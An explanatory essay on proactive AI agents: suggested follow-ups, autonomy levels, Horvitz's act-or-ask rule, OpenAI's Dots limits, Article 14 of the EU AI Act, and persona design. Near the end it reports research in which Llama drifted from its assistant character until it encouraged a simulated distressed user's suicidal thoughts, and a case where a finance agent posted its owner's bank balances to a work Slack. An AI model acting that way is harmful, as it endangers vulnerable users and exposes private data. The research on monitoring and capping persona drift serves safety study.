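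Other companies differ in who can turn suggestions off. Gumloop's *How Do I Turn Off Suggested Follow-Up Questions in Agent Chat?* says that agents show up to three suggestions by default and that each agent has its own switch. In April 2026, Magier asked on Atlassian's community forum how to remove suggestions from Rovo, the company's assistant. Another member replied that users had no personal setting and that an administrator would have to block Rovo's access to apps. If that is right, an employee can get rid of the suggestions only if the organisation gives up much more of the product.

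### What suggestions do to the range of people's requests

Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, tested suggestions on people who wanted something different but couldn't say what. The 28 participants browsed social media feeds in which about 80 percent of posts came from two or three categories. Half then used an assistant that described the feed, offered a few options to click, such as "Surprise me with something completely new", and asked at most one follow-up question. The other half had a chat panel with the same model, which asked "How can I help you?" and waited.

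In 15 minutes, people with the suggestions viewed posts from an average of 7.4 categories, compared with 4.1 for people with the chat panel. The researchers also measured variety with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of viewed posts that belong to category i. Dividing attention equally between two categories gives an entropy of 1 bit, and dividing it equally among four gives 2 bits. Entropy rose by 1.24 bits with suggestions and by 0.43 bits with the chat panel.

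Suggestions can therefore widen what people see. But once a participant chose a direction, the software replaced 20 to 30 percent of the posts at each refresh, so part of the increase came from what the system inserted. Unlike the chat panel, the assistant with suggestions started the conversation, commented on the person's habits and supplied the options, and the experiment cannot show which of these differences caused the gain.

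The study also doesn't show whether suggestions keep people in a conversation longer, because every participant had the same 15 minutes. Browsing a feed also differs from asking a chatbot about a medical operation or an unpaid invoice. The study is weak evidence of how suggested questions affect people's own questions over weeks of ordinary use.

A company could measure how suggestions affect what users ask for by showing them to some users, chosen at random, and hiding them from others. In an invented example, 100 designers see a late-fee button under a payment reminder, and 15 add a fee. Another 100 see no button, and 4 of them ask for a fee themselves. The button therefore accounts for about 11 of the 15 fees. A company that looked only at the button's acceptance rate would see all 15 as correct predictions of what the designers wanted.

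### Whether people feel in control

In Xie and Qi's experiment, participants who received suggestions rated the acceptability of the assistant's initiative at 5.61 out of 7, while those with the chat panel rated its more passive behaviour at 4.18. Perceived control averaged 5.14 with suggestions and 4.89 without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .51).

With only 14 people in each group, that result doesn't establish that control was equal. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the reported averages and spreads, runs from about half a point less control with suggestions to one point more. The result also reflects how much control people felt, and a person can feel entirely in control while choosing from a list someone else wrote.

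Writing is a harder test because an interruption can break a thought. *AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that watches how people type and offers help with a story after a short pause. Eleven people compared it with ordinary prompting. The results gave initial evidence that it helped them express themselves and explore ideas, but also revealed tensions over timing and control. In a second study with ten people, the system drew on typing behaviour as well as the text, and writers engaged with its suggestions considerably more. This supports the way the system chose suggestions, but doesn't show that the writers kept the direction they had planned.

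In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied 16 people who spent a week using writing assistants whose roles and timing they had set themselves. A user could, for instance, create a partner that looked for weak evidence and stepped in only when she paused after an unsupported claim. Participants often ignored suggestions so as not to break their flow. They found them less intrusive when the display was light and the wording did not tell them what to do. The researchers left every timing option unselected at the start so that a default would not influence people's choices, a precaution few commercial products take.

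In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) separated what an assistant may observe from how far it may take part, two settings that products usually combine. Their assistant, SpotMe, could follow a user's screen, speech and mouse activity as she explored a public dashboard about police use of force. Users could keep it silent, let it ask before helping, or let it help directly. They could also open a record of its decisions, including some of those to stay silent.

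Sixteen people used SpotMe, inspected its decisions, and then adjusted its settings. Some kept every source of information available but restricted the assistant to asking or staying silent. Thirteen participants rated its timing positively, but one described feeling "pressure" when it responded to a thought that was still forming. Participants chose their settings at the end of a roughly 90-minute session on a researcher's computer, so they might want different ones for everyday work.

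Some participants also changed how they clicked, highlighted and spoke so that SpotMe could follow them better. An assistant can evidently influence how people work before they accept anything from it. A setting that mutes the assistant but allows it to continue monitoring the user may not remove that influence.

### "You can always ignore it"

Defenders of suggestions have good reason to say that the user remains free because she can ignore them. In both coding agents, a suggestion disappears as soon as the user types something else. The writers in Zhang and colleagues' study ignored many suggestions, and in Xie and Qi's study, 4 of the 9 people who started a third round of conversation switched to writing their own requests.

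An empty box also has drawbacks. Half of the people with the chat panel did not open it in the first five minutes, and four of those seven later said they hadn't known what to say. For them, a list of options made it easier to ask for anything at all.

But users who can decline a suggestion still don't decide which suggestions they are offered. Everyone who received suggestions in Xie and Qi's study could also type, yet in the first round 13 of 14 only clicked. One participant said she would never have thought to ask for a surprise, but recognised the option as exactly what she wanted. The suggestion may have put an existing wish into words or created a new one, and she would have had trouble telling which.

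A suggestion can direct someone's attention even if she ignores it. The designer may reject the suggestion to charge a late fee and still spend the next minute considering how much pressure to apply, when the better question is whether she agreed to a later payment date.

A suggested prompt probably steers people less if they had a goal before they saw it. A developer who has already decided to run the tests loses nothing by accepting a suggestion to run them, but someone who is still working out what they think has no request of their own to compare with the suggestions. The ability to ignore suggestions therefore protects people least in open-ended work, where they are also most likely to find suggestions helpful.

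### Choices for designers and users

A suggestion should wait until the answer is complete and the user has had time to read it. Claude Code and Qwen Code don't show suggestions after an error or in plan mode, where the user is still deciding what the agent should do. Claude Code also shows them less often after a user leaves many in a row unused, which is a sensible default. For open questions, a user can keep to her own line of thought by writing down her next question before she looks at the list.

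One suggestion works well when the next step is predictable. When the user is exploring, two or three are useful only if they lead in different directions, and at least one should question the work so far. Claude Code has a similar feature, off by default, that uses a separate model request to look for something the user may have missed, such as a trade-off the agent made without mentioning it. A free text box should stay visible beside any list of suggestions, and the user should be able to finish without dismissing anything.

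Dimmed text shows that the software wrote a suggestion, but the dimming disappears once the user sends it. A product should record which messages began as suggestions and whether the user edited them. Without that record, nobody can later tell how much of a conversation the user started.

When a suggested prompt is a question that only produces more text, it is reasonable to send it as soon as the user accepts it. If the assistant can send messages, spend money or change files, accepting should only fill in the text, and the user should have to press a different key to send it.

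Users should have one switch that turns off both the suggested follow-up buttons and the offers inside answers. Without one, a custom instruction that describes how an answer should end seems to work better than a general request for no follow-up questions. An organisation can disable suggestions in Claude Code for everyone, but it has to change two settings, because otherwise employees could turn the suggestions back on.

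## Deciding what the system may start without being asked

A suggested prompt does nothing until the user accepts it. Work that the system starts on its own has no such step, so the user has to decide beforehand what may trigger it, which data the system may read, and which actions the system may take without a new request.

The freelance designer might write, "When an invoice is 14 days overdue, read my accounts and my emails with that client and draft a reminder, but don't send it." If she leaves part of this out, the agent or the company that makes it will decide that part for her. If she omits the 14 days, for example, the agent has to decide when a payment counts as late.

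### Triggers, data and actions

Unlike a schedule, an event trigger lets other people affect when work begins. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* describes OpenAI's example of a presentation that ChatGPT updates when new feedback arrives by email. Anyone who can send such an email can start the work, so it makes sense to specify whose emails can trigger an update.

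Triggers can also outlast the reason for them. A daily check on a client's payments will keep running after the client has paid unless somebody ends it. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes a single page that lists a user's tasks and lets her edit, pause or delete each one. Reading that list every month or so is an easy way to find permissions she has forgotten.

Limits on data can be too tight as well as too loose. If the designer's agent is allowed to read her accounts but not her email, it won't find the message in which she gave the client until the end of October. Users can also overlook some limits. In June 2026, CMOtech reported that a scheduled task created inside a ChatGPT project could not open that project's files. A user who created a task in the same project as her contracts might reasonably have expected it to consult them.

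Permission to read is riskier when combined with permission to act. An agent that may read a whole inbox and send one kind of message can put anything from the inbox into that message. For each kind of work, the designer should therefore consider together what the agent can read and what it can send.

### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or doing nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, set out a rule for deciding what a system may start without being asked. His prototype, LookOut, read email in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted help, or do nothing.

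The rule compares the average result of each choice. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action. Each choice has one value if she wants it and another if she doesn't, so:

Expected value = p × (value if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value if unwanted)

The system makes whichever choice has the highest expected value. The following values are invented, for an agent that could send a payment reminder:

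| Choice | If she wants it | If she doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | −4 | 5p − 4 |
| Ask | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.9p − 0.2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Asking is worth a little less than acting when she wants the reminder, because she has to stop and answer. When she doesn't want it, a question takes a moment of her attention, while a sent reminder could offend a client. If p is the probability that she wants the reminder, asking is better than doing nothing when 0.9p − 0.2 > 0, or p is above about 0.22. Acting is better than asking when 5p − 4 > 0.9p − 0.2, or p is above about 0.93.

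The upper threshold is higher than most people would guess. When the agent is right four times out of five (p = 0.8), acting has an expected value of 0, the same as doing nothing, while asking has an expected value of 0.52.

Now suppose the agent only files a receipt, and she can move it back in a few seconds. If the harm from an unwanted action is 0.5 instead of 4, the expected value of acting becomes 1.5p − 0.5, and acting beats asking above p = 0.5. The agent can reasonably do much more without asking because its mistakes do less harm, even though it is no better at guessing what she wants. This is a good argument for building undo functions before trying to improve the agent's predictions.

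The thresholds also depend on the other values in the table. Doing nothing is set at 0, which is wrong for something like a tax deadline. If staying silent about a filing she needed is worth −2, asking beats doing nothing above p ≈ 0.07. Interruptions can also be worse than −0.2. If she is presenting to a client and an unwanted question is worth −1, asking beats doing nothing only above p ≈ 0.59. Horvitz took timing seriously for this reason, and LookOut waited longer before offering help with a long email so that the user could read it first.

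### What the rule assumes

Someone has to assign every outcome a value on the same scale before the rule can be used. If the product's maker chooses the values, it may count a question as more annoying than the user would, and the agent will act without asking more often than she would like. The values in the table also cover only the designer's own gains and losses, so the calculation ignores the harm to a client who receives a mistaken demand for money, unless the designer includes it.

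Asking has a high value in the table only because we assume she reads the question and answers it correctly. People who answer many such questions stop reading them closely, a problem discussed later under approvals. The rule also treats each action separately, but ten small changes to a set of accounts may be hard to undo as a group even if each is reversible on its own.

The hardest part is usually estimating *p*. A language model can output a probability, but events to which it assigns a 90 percent probability may not happen 90 percent of the time. The designer's log of 20 self-started tasks is a better starting point, since it puts *p* between 0.4 and 0.8. That is precise enough for sending reminders, because the agent should ask whenever *p* is between 0.22 and 0.93, and the whole range falls within those limits. For filing receipts, the range includes the threshold of 0.5, so she can't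 yet tell what the agent should do.

Evidence that justifies acting alone takes much longer to collect. She would need about 40 wanted reminders in a row before the record supported a *p* above 0.93 with 95 percent confidence. Even that would be an average over past reminders, which can't show that the agreement to wait until the end of October makes *p* close to zero for one client. *p* is hardest to know for new users, rare tasks and recently changed circumstances, and in those cases the agent should ask or do nothing.

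### Five levels of autonomy

Most people will choose or accept a general arrangement for who does what, rather than write down probabilities for their agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes five such arrangements by the user's role. The invoice examples here are not from the essay.

| Level and user's role | Control the user keeps | Chasing unpaid invoices |
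|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | She plans the work, and the agent acts only when she calls on it or approves its offer | She finds the late invoice and asks for a draft |
| 2. Collaborator | She can edit the plan, do some of the work herself and take over at any time | The agent writes to most clients, and she handles the difficult one |
| 3. Consultant | She can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over | The agent plans the month's reminders and asks her how firm to be |
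| 4. Approver | She can approve or refuse certain actions and supply what the agent lacks, such as a password | The agent does everything and asks only before it sends |
| 5. Observer | She can read the log and use an emergency off-switch | The agent sends the reminders, and she reads about them later |

Levels 3 and 4 are easy to confuse because the agent contacts the user at both. At level 3 it asks what she wants from a reminder, whereas at level 4 it has already chosen the wording and asks for a yes or no.

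The essay treats autonomy as something a developer chooses, separately from how capable the agent is. It also separates autonomy from agency, the range of things an agent can do with its tools. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency, while an agent with dozens of tools that stops for feedback has the reverse. A user can therefore lower the risk by asking the agent to check with her more often or by taking tools away from it.

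These levels describe the user's part in a task after it begins, not who chose it. The essay defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, but self-started work may have no such request. Suppose an agent searches the designer's accounts, decides to chase a client, and asks her before sending the message. It looks like a level 4 agent, and so does one that she told to chase that client. The level doesn't record that she let the first agent decide whether to chase the client. Anyone who uses the five levels to set up an agent should also list what may trigger it to start a task.

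The essay also proposes that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent operates. Testers would run the agent alone, then gradually add human help until it passed. An agent that succeeded alone would count as level 5. This test seems to make the level depend on capability again, because it measures how much help an agent needs, and a very capable agent may still have been built to ask. The renewal rule, under which a certificate would lapse when the agent received new tools or moved to a new setting, is more useful. A user can apply the same rule at home by reviewing the permissions she has granted whenever she connects another app.

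### The dispute over full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, because risks to people grow as users hand over more control. A false sentence in a chat misleads one reader, who may notice the error, but an agent acts on the same error. A useful agent also needs access to private data and accounts, so a mistake or an attack can do more damage. And people tend to trust fluent systems too much, which makes them less likely to step in.

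Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits people set in advance. Nobody can list beforehand what such an agent might do. They found benefits at lower levels of autonomy, such as speed and help with tedious work, but no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify its risks. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. People prevented a disaster by checking the alert against other warning systems.

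The danger of letting an agent act without being asked depends on what it can affect, and human involvement doesn't always reduce that danger. A spam filter makes thousands of decisions without asking, and hardly anyone wants to approve each one, because the filter can do only one thing and the user can retrieve a lost message. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* accepts that the risks of level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but gives two possible exceptions. One is an agent working in a closed environment, where its actions can't affect the outside world. The other is an agent working with material so complex that a person who intervened would add errors the agent would have avoided.

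Both exceptions are reasonable, but a developer would have to show that the environment is closed, or that people make the results worse. The spam filter is also a weak comparison for an agent that writes its own code, because the filter's safety comes from having a short, fixed list of possible actions. The two sides disagree mainly about whether anyone can reliably limit the consequences in advance. If someone can, a ban on full autonomy would rule out some useful and fairly safe systems; otherwise, Mitchell and colleagues have the better argument.

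Personal agents mostly belong in the second group, because they work with real inboxes and real money, and the designer understands her clients better than her agent does. But the 1980 case also shows that keeping a person involved is not enough. The people who caught the error had a separate source to compare with the alarm. A designer who approves a reminder after reading only the agent's summary has no such source.

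### How OpenAI limits Dots

OpenAI turns these choices into settings for its Dots. It calls a dot's background work between assigned tasks proactive research. According to help pages that Search Engine Journal quoted the day after the launch, a dot can read permitted sources and save private notes during this research. Its research tools cannot directly send messages to other people, change content through plugins, or control a browser or computer.

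Users can also write Custom Rules, which sort actions into those the dot may do alone, those that need approval and those it may never do, as Digital Trends explains. These rules can make a dot more or less free in its other work, but neither they nor the dot can lift the limits on proactive research. This design is sensible because nobody asked for the research, so *p* is least certain there. The company limits the harm from a wrong guess by allowing only reading and notes, and a user can't remove that protection by writing a careless rule.

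The word "directly" matters, though, because the limit applies to the research tools. Once the research turns something up, the dot's usual rules and safety checks govern what it does next. Suppose a dot notices an overdue invoice overnight. If the designer's rules require approval for every email, she will find a draft in the morning. If she has allowed it to send reminders without approval, it may send one despite the read-only limit on the research. She should write her Custom Rules assuming that the dot will apply them to things it found by itself.

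For actions outside research, a dot starts with OpenAI's own rules about when to act and when to ask, according to the launch post quoted in Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check before a dot acts. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила dots* (2026) reports that critical actions, such as changing an account password, always require the user's direct involvement, whatever she writes.

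Scheduled tasks follow different rules from proactive research. A dot can run one-time or recurring checks across connected apps, and ChatGPT's scheduled tasks can also respond to supported events in Gmail, Slack or GitHub. Search Engine Journal notes that scheduled results and proactive updates appear in the same conversation. A user who wants to know which limits applied to an update has to find out whether it came from a scheduled task or proactive research.

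Permissions can also allow more than the user intended. Dots share their plugin permissions with ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. If the designer connected her email to ChatGPT last year to search for one old contract, her dot may be able to use that connection now. She should review her connected apps before she creates a dot.

### What the agent remembers

Limits on reading control what an agent can look up now, but the agent may also use what it saved earlier. At launch, disconnecting an app from a dot stopped new access but didn't erase what the dot had stored. Users could not view or edit individual memories, but they could reset the dot, which deleted its memories, conversations and scheduled tasks.

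This makes the agent's guesses harder to correct. Suppose the dot has saved a note that a client "always pays late", based on one bad month two years ago. The dot could then chase that client sooner than others, and the designer would see only the reminders. She could tell the dot that it was wrong, but she couldn't open the note to check that the correction had replaced it.

Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* describes a memory summary that Google offers to Gemini users in the United States with a paid plan. The summary lists the main details Gemini has gathered, and users can rewrite or delete any line. Gemini also keeps a history of these changes. Turning memory off stops Gemini from saving new facts but leaves the old ones in place, so a user who wants those removed must also delete them.

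The comparison is imperfect because the summary covers the major details and may leave out smaller ones that still affect an answer. The summary also belongs to the Gemini assistant, and Engadget does not report whether it covers everything that Gemini Spark, Google's always-on agent, might save. Still, deleting one wrong line is a much better remedy than erasing everything the agent has learned about the user's work.

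### What changed in December 2026

On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers and to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announces new controls but no change to the read-only limit on research. Users can now see what a dot is working on and what it is watching in the background, and can delete tasks. A new Privacy Center brings together choices about what dots can access and do. Dots can also make purchases, but the user has to approve each one.

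Users' control over memory improved less. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that users could ask a dot not to use certain information, but still couldn't delete a specific memory without deleting the whole dot. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention a way to inspect individual memories, so the main weakness from the launch seems to have remained.

OpenAI also says that dots have become less likely to ask for permission that the user has already given. In Horvitz's terms, the product now treats an earlier yes as evidence that *p* is high. This will avoid many pointless questions, but the result depends on what the dot counts as the same request. If the designer approved a firm reminder to one client, she hasn't necessarily approved one to her oldest customer. A Custom Rule that requires approval for each new recipient would make that limit clear.

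The default for large organisations also changed. When dots launched in September, they were off in Enterprise workspaces until an administrator enabled them. OpenAI now turns them on by default, so an administrator who does nothing leaves them on.

Individual users can also start background work with very little thought. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) describes setting up a dot after clicking the tab at random on her phone. Without further input, it began sending her notifications about things it had noticed. These impressed her, and her account is fair evidence of how useful such agents can be, but the dot started its research before she had said what she wanted it to look for.

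### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law requires human oversight for some AI systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers those that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market under their own name, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the risks, the setting and how autonomous the system is. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

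- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action beforehand, but it does seem to require more than a level 5 agent offers. An observer can only read the log and shut everything down, but the Act also expects people to be able to override or reverse particular results. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must in most cases separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

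These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the amending law took effect on 27 July. The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Until the relevant date, a company selling a personal agent in Europe does not have to meet Article 14, even if the agent has a high-risk use.

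Many personal agents may stay outside it even after those dates. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their purpose, and a high degree of autonomy does not make a system high-risk. The listed uses include hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and access to public benefits. An agent that sorts receipts and drafts payment reminders does not obviously fit any listed use, although it may read a person's whole inbox and run day and night.

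If the designer's studio grows, she might use the same agent to filter job applications, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. She might then have duties under the Act herself, and under some conditions the Act treats a business that gives a general system a high-risk purpose as the system's provider. She should get legal advice on each use that affects someone's job, credit or schooling before she lets an agent start that work.

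### Writing the limits down

Since the law leaves most of these choices open, the designer has to make them herself. She can do it on a single page, with a row for each kind of work:

| Work | May start when | May read | May do alone | Must ask before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment reminders | An invoice is 14 days overdue | Accounts and all email with that client | Write a draft | Sending it or adding a fee |
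| Receipts | A receipt arrives by email | That email and its attachments | File a copy and keep the original | Deleting anything |
| Bank transfers | She requests one | The invoice and the payee's details | Prepare the form | Paying |

Her rules for reminders and receipts follow from Horvitz's thresholds. A misfiled copy of a receipt does little harm, so the agent can act when it is only fairly sure. A sent reminder is hard to take back, and the agent hasn't had the 40 good results in a row that would justify sending one without her seeing it first. It may start a bank transfer only when she asks, because a wrong payment could cost more than the agent saves her in a year.

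She should test each row with a harmless case before relying on it, such as an overdue invoice addressed to herself. The product's settings may not match her wording, and a test will show whether the agent interprets "draft" as she intended. She should also give each row an end date. If she still wants the work done when that date arrives, she can renew the row in a minute, but if she has forgotten why she allowed it, the agent should stop.

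## Assigning and supervising personas

Many products divide up an agent's work by persona, rather than by task as a page of limits does. The user creates several agents, gives each a name and a job, and expects each one to keep to its job. The designer might have a Bookkeeper that reads her bank account and a Client Manager that writes to customers. The software has to enforce this separation, because the names alone won't keep her bank balance from her customers.

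### Three uses of a persona

A working role lasts only for a single task, as when a program prompts a model to plan a job, do it and then criticize the result. A standing named agent lasts for months and builds up its own memory and habits. A changeable character shifts during use, either because the model gradually drifts from its instructions or because the agent can rewrite them.

| Use of the persona | Who chooses it | Whether the user can see a change |
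|---|---|---|
| Working role, such as planner, critic or reviewer | The user, the developer or the model itself | Only in the record of the run, if the product keeps one |
| Standing named agent | The user, or a colleague who shares the agent with a team | In the settings, but what the agent has learned may be harder to inspect |
| Changeable character | Nobody, if the behaviour drifts, or the agent, if it edits its own file | Drift appears only in behaviour, and an edit only if someone opens the file |

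A standing agent's role can also move from its settings to its memory. Grok Bot, a product for running several always-on agents, used to have a description field for each agent's detailed instructions. Copes explains in *A deep dive into Grok Bot* that personal Bots no longer have this field, so the user sends the role as a first message and asks the Bot to remember it. SpaceXSI's *Frequently asked questions* recommends checking what a Bot remembers by asking it. The model writes a new answer each time and may leave something out, so whoever writes the role should keep a copy.

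### Whether personas improve the work

In multi-persona prompting, one model plays several experts who discuss a problem. A well-known early version is Solo Performance Prompting, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023. If the designer used it to decide how to answer a client who disputes an invoice, it would work roughly like this:

1. The prompt asks the model which people could help. The model might name a bookkeeper, a contract lawyer and the client.
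2. The model writes a first comment in the voice of each.
3. In the role of leader, it drafts a reply from those comments.
4. It criticizes the draft in the other voices and revises it until they all accept it.
5. It gives the final version to the designer.

One model writes all of this as a single text, so the lawyer and the bookkeeper have the same knowledge, and neither can look anything up unless the software gives the model tools. Wang and colleagues reported better results from GPT-4 on tasks such as logic puzzles and stories that had to include trivia answers, but weaker models did not benefit. Today's models are very different from those of 2023, so the results may not apply to them.

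Simply telling a model that it is an expert did worse in a later test. *Playing Pretend* (2025), a Wharton School study, tested six models on difficult multiple-choice questions with and without personas. Expert personas generally did not improve accuracy, while personas with little knowledge, such as a young child, often reduced it. This is plausible, since calling a model a physicist doesn't teach it any physics, but telling it to answer like a child can keep it from using what it knows. A persona may still help with tone or layout, which multiple-choice questions don't measure.

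A persona prompt usually contains practical instructions as well as a title, and the instructions may matter more. The role Copes wrote for a Bot that reviews his website every day lists which sources to check, which periods to compare, where to save the report and what needs approval. It doesn't claim that the Bot is brilliant. This is one developer's advice, and he did not compare the role with another version, but a user can easily do so.

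Suppose the designer has an agent sort 100 old receipts twice, with the same instructions each time, but calls it "an expert accountant" only the first time. Both versions sort the same 80 receipts correctly and the same 5 incorrectly. Of the other 15, the expert version gets 9 right and the plain version gets the remaining 6. If the title made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 60 percent of the time, so the expert version's three-receipt lead gives her no good reason to keep the title for accuracy.

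### Why a critic on the same model is not an independent check

A reviewer persona can miss more errors than its designer expects, because the same model may repeat its mistakes. Suppose a model misreads 10 invoices in 100, and the designer has it read each one again as "the reviewer", with the same error rate. If the two readings failed independently, both would be wrong on only 1 invoice in 100. But if the reviewer also misreads half of the invoices that the first reading got wrong, both are wrong on 5, five times as many as a designer who assumed independence would expect.

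The answering and reviewing personas are likely to make the same errors because they use the same trained model. If that model tends to read European dates in the American order, assigning it a reviewer persona won't correct the tendency. The reviewer usually also receives the first answer and the reasoning behind it, which can lead it to the same conclusion.

Even different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, and the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Using a different model as a check is probably better than giving the same model a different persona, but the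 check still isn't independent.

In some products, the user can't tell whether two personas run on the same model. According to SpaceXSI, Grok Bot picks a model for each task without showing which one, and the choice can differ from one request to the next. A Bot called Reviewer may therefore run on the same model as the Bot it reviews.

A critic persona that runs on the same model can still find errors visible in the text, such as a missing due date or a total that doesn't add up. To find a misread invoice, somebody has to compare the result with something the model didn't write, such as the bank statement, a calculation in ordinary software or the client's original email.

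### How researchers measure persona drift

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Researchers can treat each list as a point in space and look for directions that correspond to changes in behaviour.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues did this for individual traits. They had a model answer the same questions under instructions to show a trait, such as flattery, and under instructions to avoid it. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gave them a direction for that trait, which they could use to monitor it and to make it stronger or weaker.

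Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far a model has moved overall from its usual character. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, whose internal workings are open to researchers. They wrote five sets of instructions for each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions under every set, for 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged how fully each answer took on the role, and the researchers discarded answers that did not. They then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role.

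They defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between two averages:

a = d − r

Here d is the model's average activation when it answers as its usual self, and r is the average of the vectors for roles it fully played. A new answer's position along the direction a gives a single score for how close the model is to its default character.

In all three models, this axis closely matches the dimension along which the roles differ most. Consultants, reviewers and evaluators lie near one end, and characters such as ghosts and bards lie near the other. The default assistant sits at the far edge of the consultants' end. The roles fell in a very similar order along this dimension in all three models, with correlations above 0.92, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of one company's training.

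The models typically still identified as an AI when playing working roles like these, which, along with the roles' position on the axis, suggests that a model playing the reviewer also stays close to its ordinary self. This is only indirect evidence that the reviewer will repeat the model's mistakes, because the axis measures character.

Lu and colleagues then tracked the score over the course of conversations. The models stayed near their default during coding and other well-defined tasks, but drifted when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

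To reduce such behaviour, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which keeps the score within its normal range. In a simplified example with invented numbers, if normal answers score at least 2 and the current one scores 1.5, the software adds 0.5 along the axis before the model continues. The researchers report that this reduced harmful or bizarre responses without making the models less capable.

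These measurements do not establish how often a deployed agent drifts, because a conversation with a simulated user is very different from three months of bookkeeping with tools and a growing memory. The finding about well-defined tasks is mildly reassuring for office agents, but someone who works late with an agent may start to confide in it. The dimensions on which the roles differed explained only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in the models' activations during ordinary chats, so a normal score leaves out much of what a model is doing.

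A user of a commercial agent usually can't see its activations, but she can keep a few test requests with known good responses, including one that the persona should refuse, and repeat them every month. The tests will reveal only large changes, and they won't show whether the persona drifted or the company replaced the model. They also won't catch an agent that makes a serious mistake while behaving exactly like a helpful assistant.

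### When "Personal CFO" posted to the work Slack

Shane Mac, the chief executive of a startup, had used Grok Bot without trouble since August 2026. According to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint, he gave an agent he named "Personal CFO" read-only access to his bank accounts and linked a separate agent, "Chief of Staff", to his work Slack. In October an employee alerted him to a message that Personal CFO had posted in the team's Slack. It listed his bank balances, the costs of a house project, and regular charges for Netflix and car insurance.

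"I thought I had things set up as separate, personal and work," Mac told the newspaper. He later wrote that the agent had mixed up chat groups with similar names and mishandled an ambiguous instruction. The Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem.

The mix-up explains why the agent chose the wrong group, but not how a personal finance agent could post to a work Slack. SpaceXSI's *Use the computer and apps* explains that all of a user's Bots share one cloud computer, including its files and signed-in browser sessions, and that every Bot can use every app the user connects. If the same was true in October, connecting Slack for Chief of Staff also let Personal CFO post there.

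In its current instructions, SpaceXSI warns users not to "use separate Bots as a security boundary." That page dates from 12 November, so it doesn't show what Mac could have read before the leak. But the company, then called SpaceXAI, had already mentioned the shared computer in its launch post of 11 August, *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026). Financial Express' *Grok Bot can see, click and type* also reported at the launch that named Bots share logins, files and browser sessions. Mac's mistake is still easy to understand, because Bots with different names, jobs and conversations look like separate workers.

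Each Bot has its own conversations and learned role, though all Bots share a few facts about the user. SpaceXSI's *Teams and enterprises* states that Bots "isolate personalities and workspaces, not compute" and advises creating a separate user account for work that needs its own logins.

The case therefore supports the general rule that separate accounts or permissions are more reliable safeguards than personas, because the software enforces them, whereas a persona is an instruction that a model can misapply. If Mac had run Personal CFO from an account with no connection to his work Slack, the same confusion could not have put his balances there.

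But even with a separate account, Personal CFO could still have confused the similarly named family chats and sent the balances to the wrong one. Mint also describes a parent who had Meta's agent Muse organize a birthday party, and it merged two invited children with the same first name into one. Giving groups clearly different names takes little effort, and Mac might have avoided the leak with that alone.

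A persona's limits also have to cover what it reveals. Read-only access prevented Personal CFO from moving Mac's money, but not from repeating what it had read. PromptQL's *Bots*, the documentation for a rival product, describes a stricter design in which a bot uses the permissions of whoever asks, and software outside the model enforces them. Yet everyone in a shared chat can read the replies, even people who couldn't open the original source. If Mac had asked such a bot for his balances in a team channel, it could have used his valid access and shown the balances to his staff.

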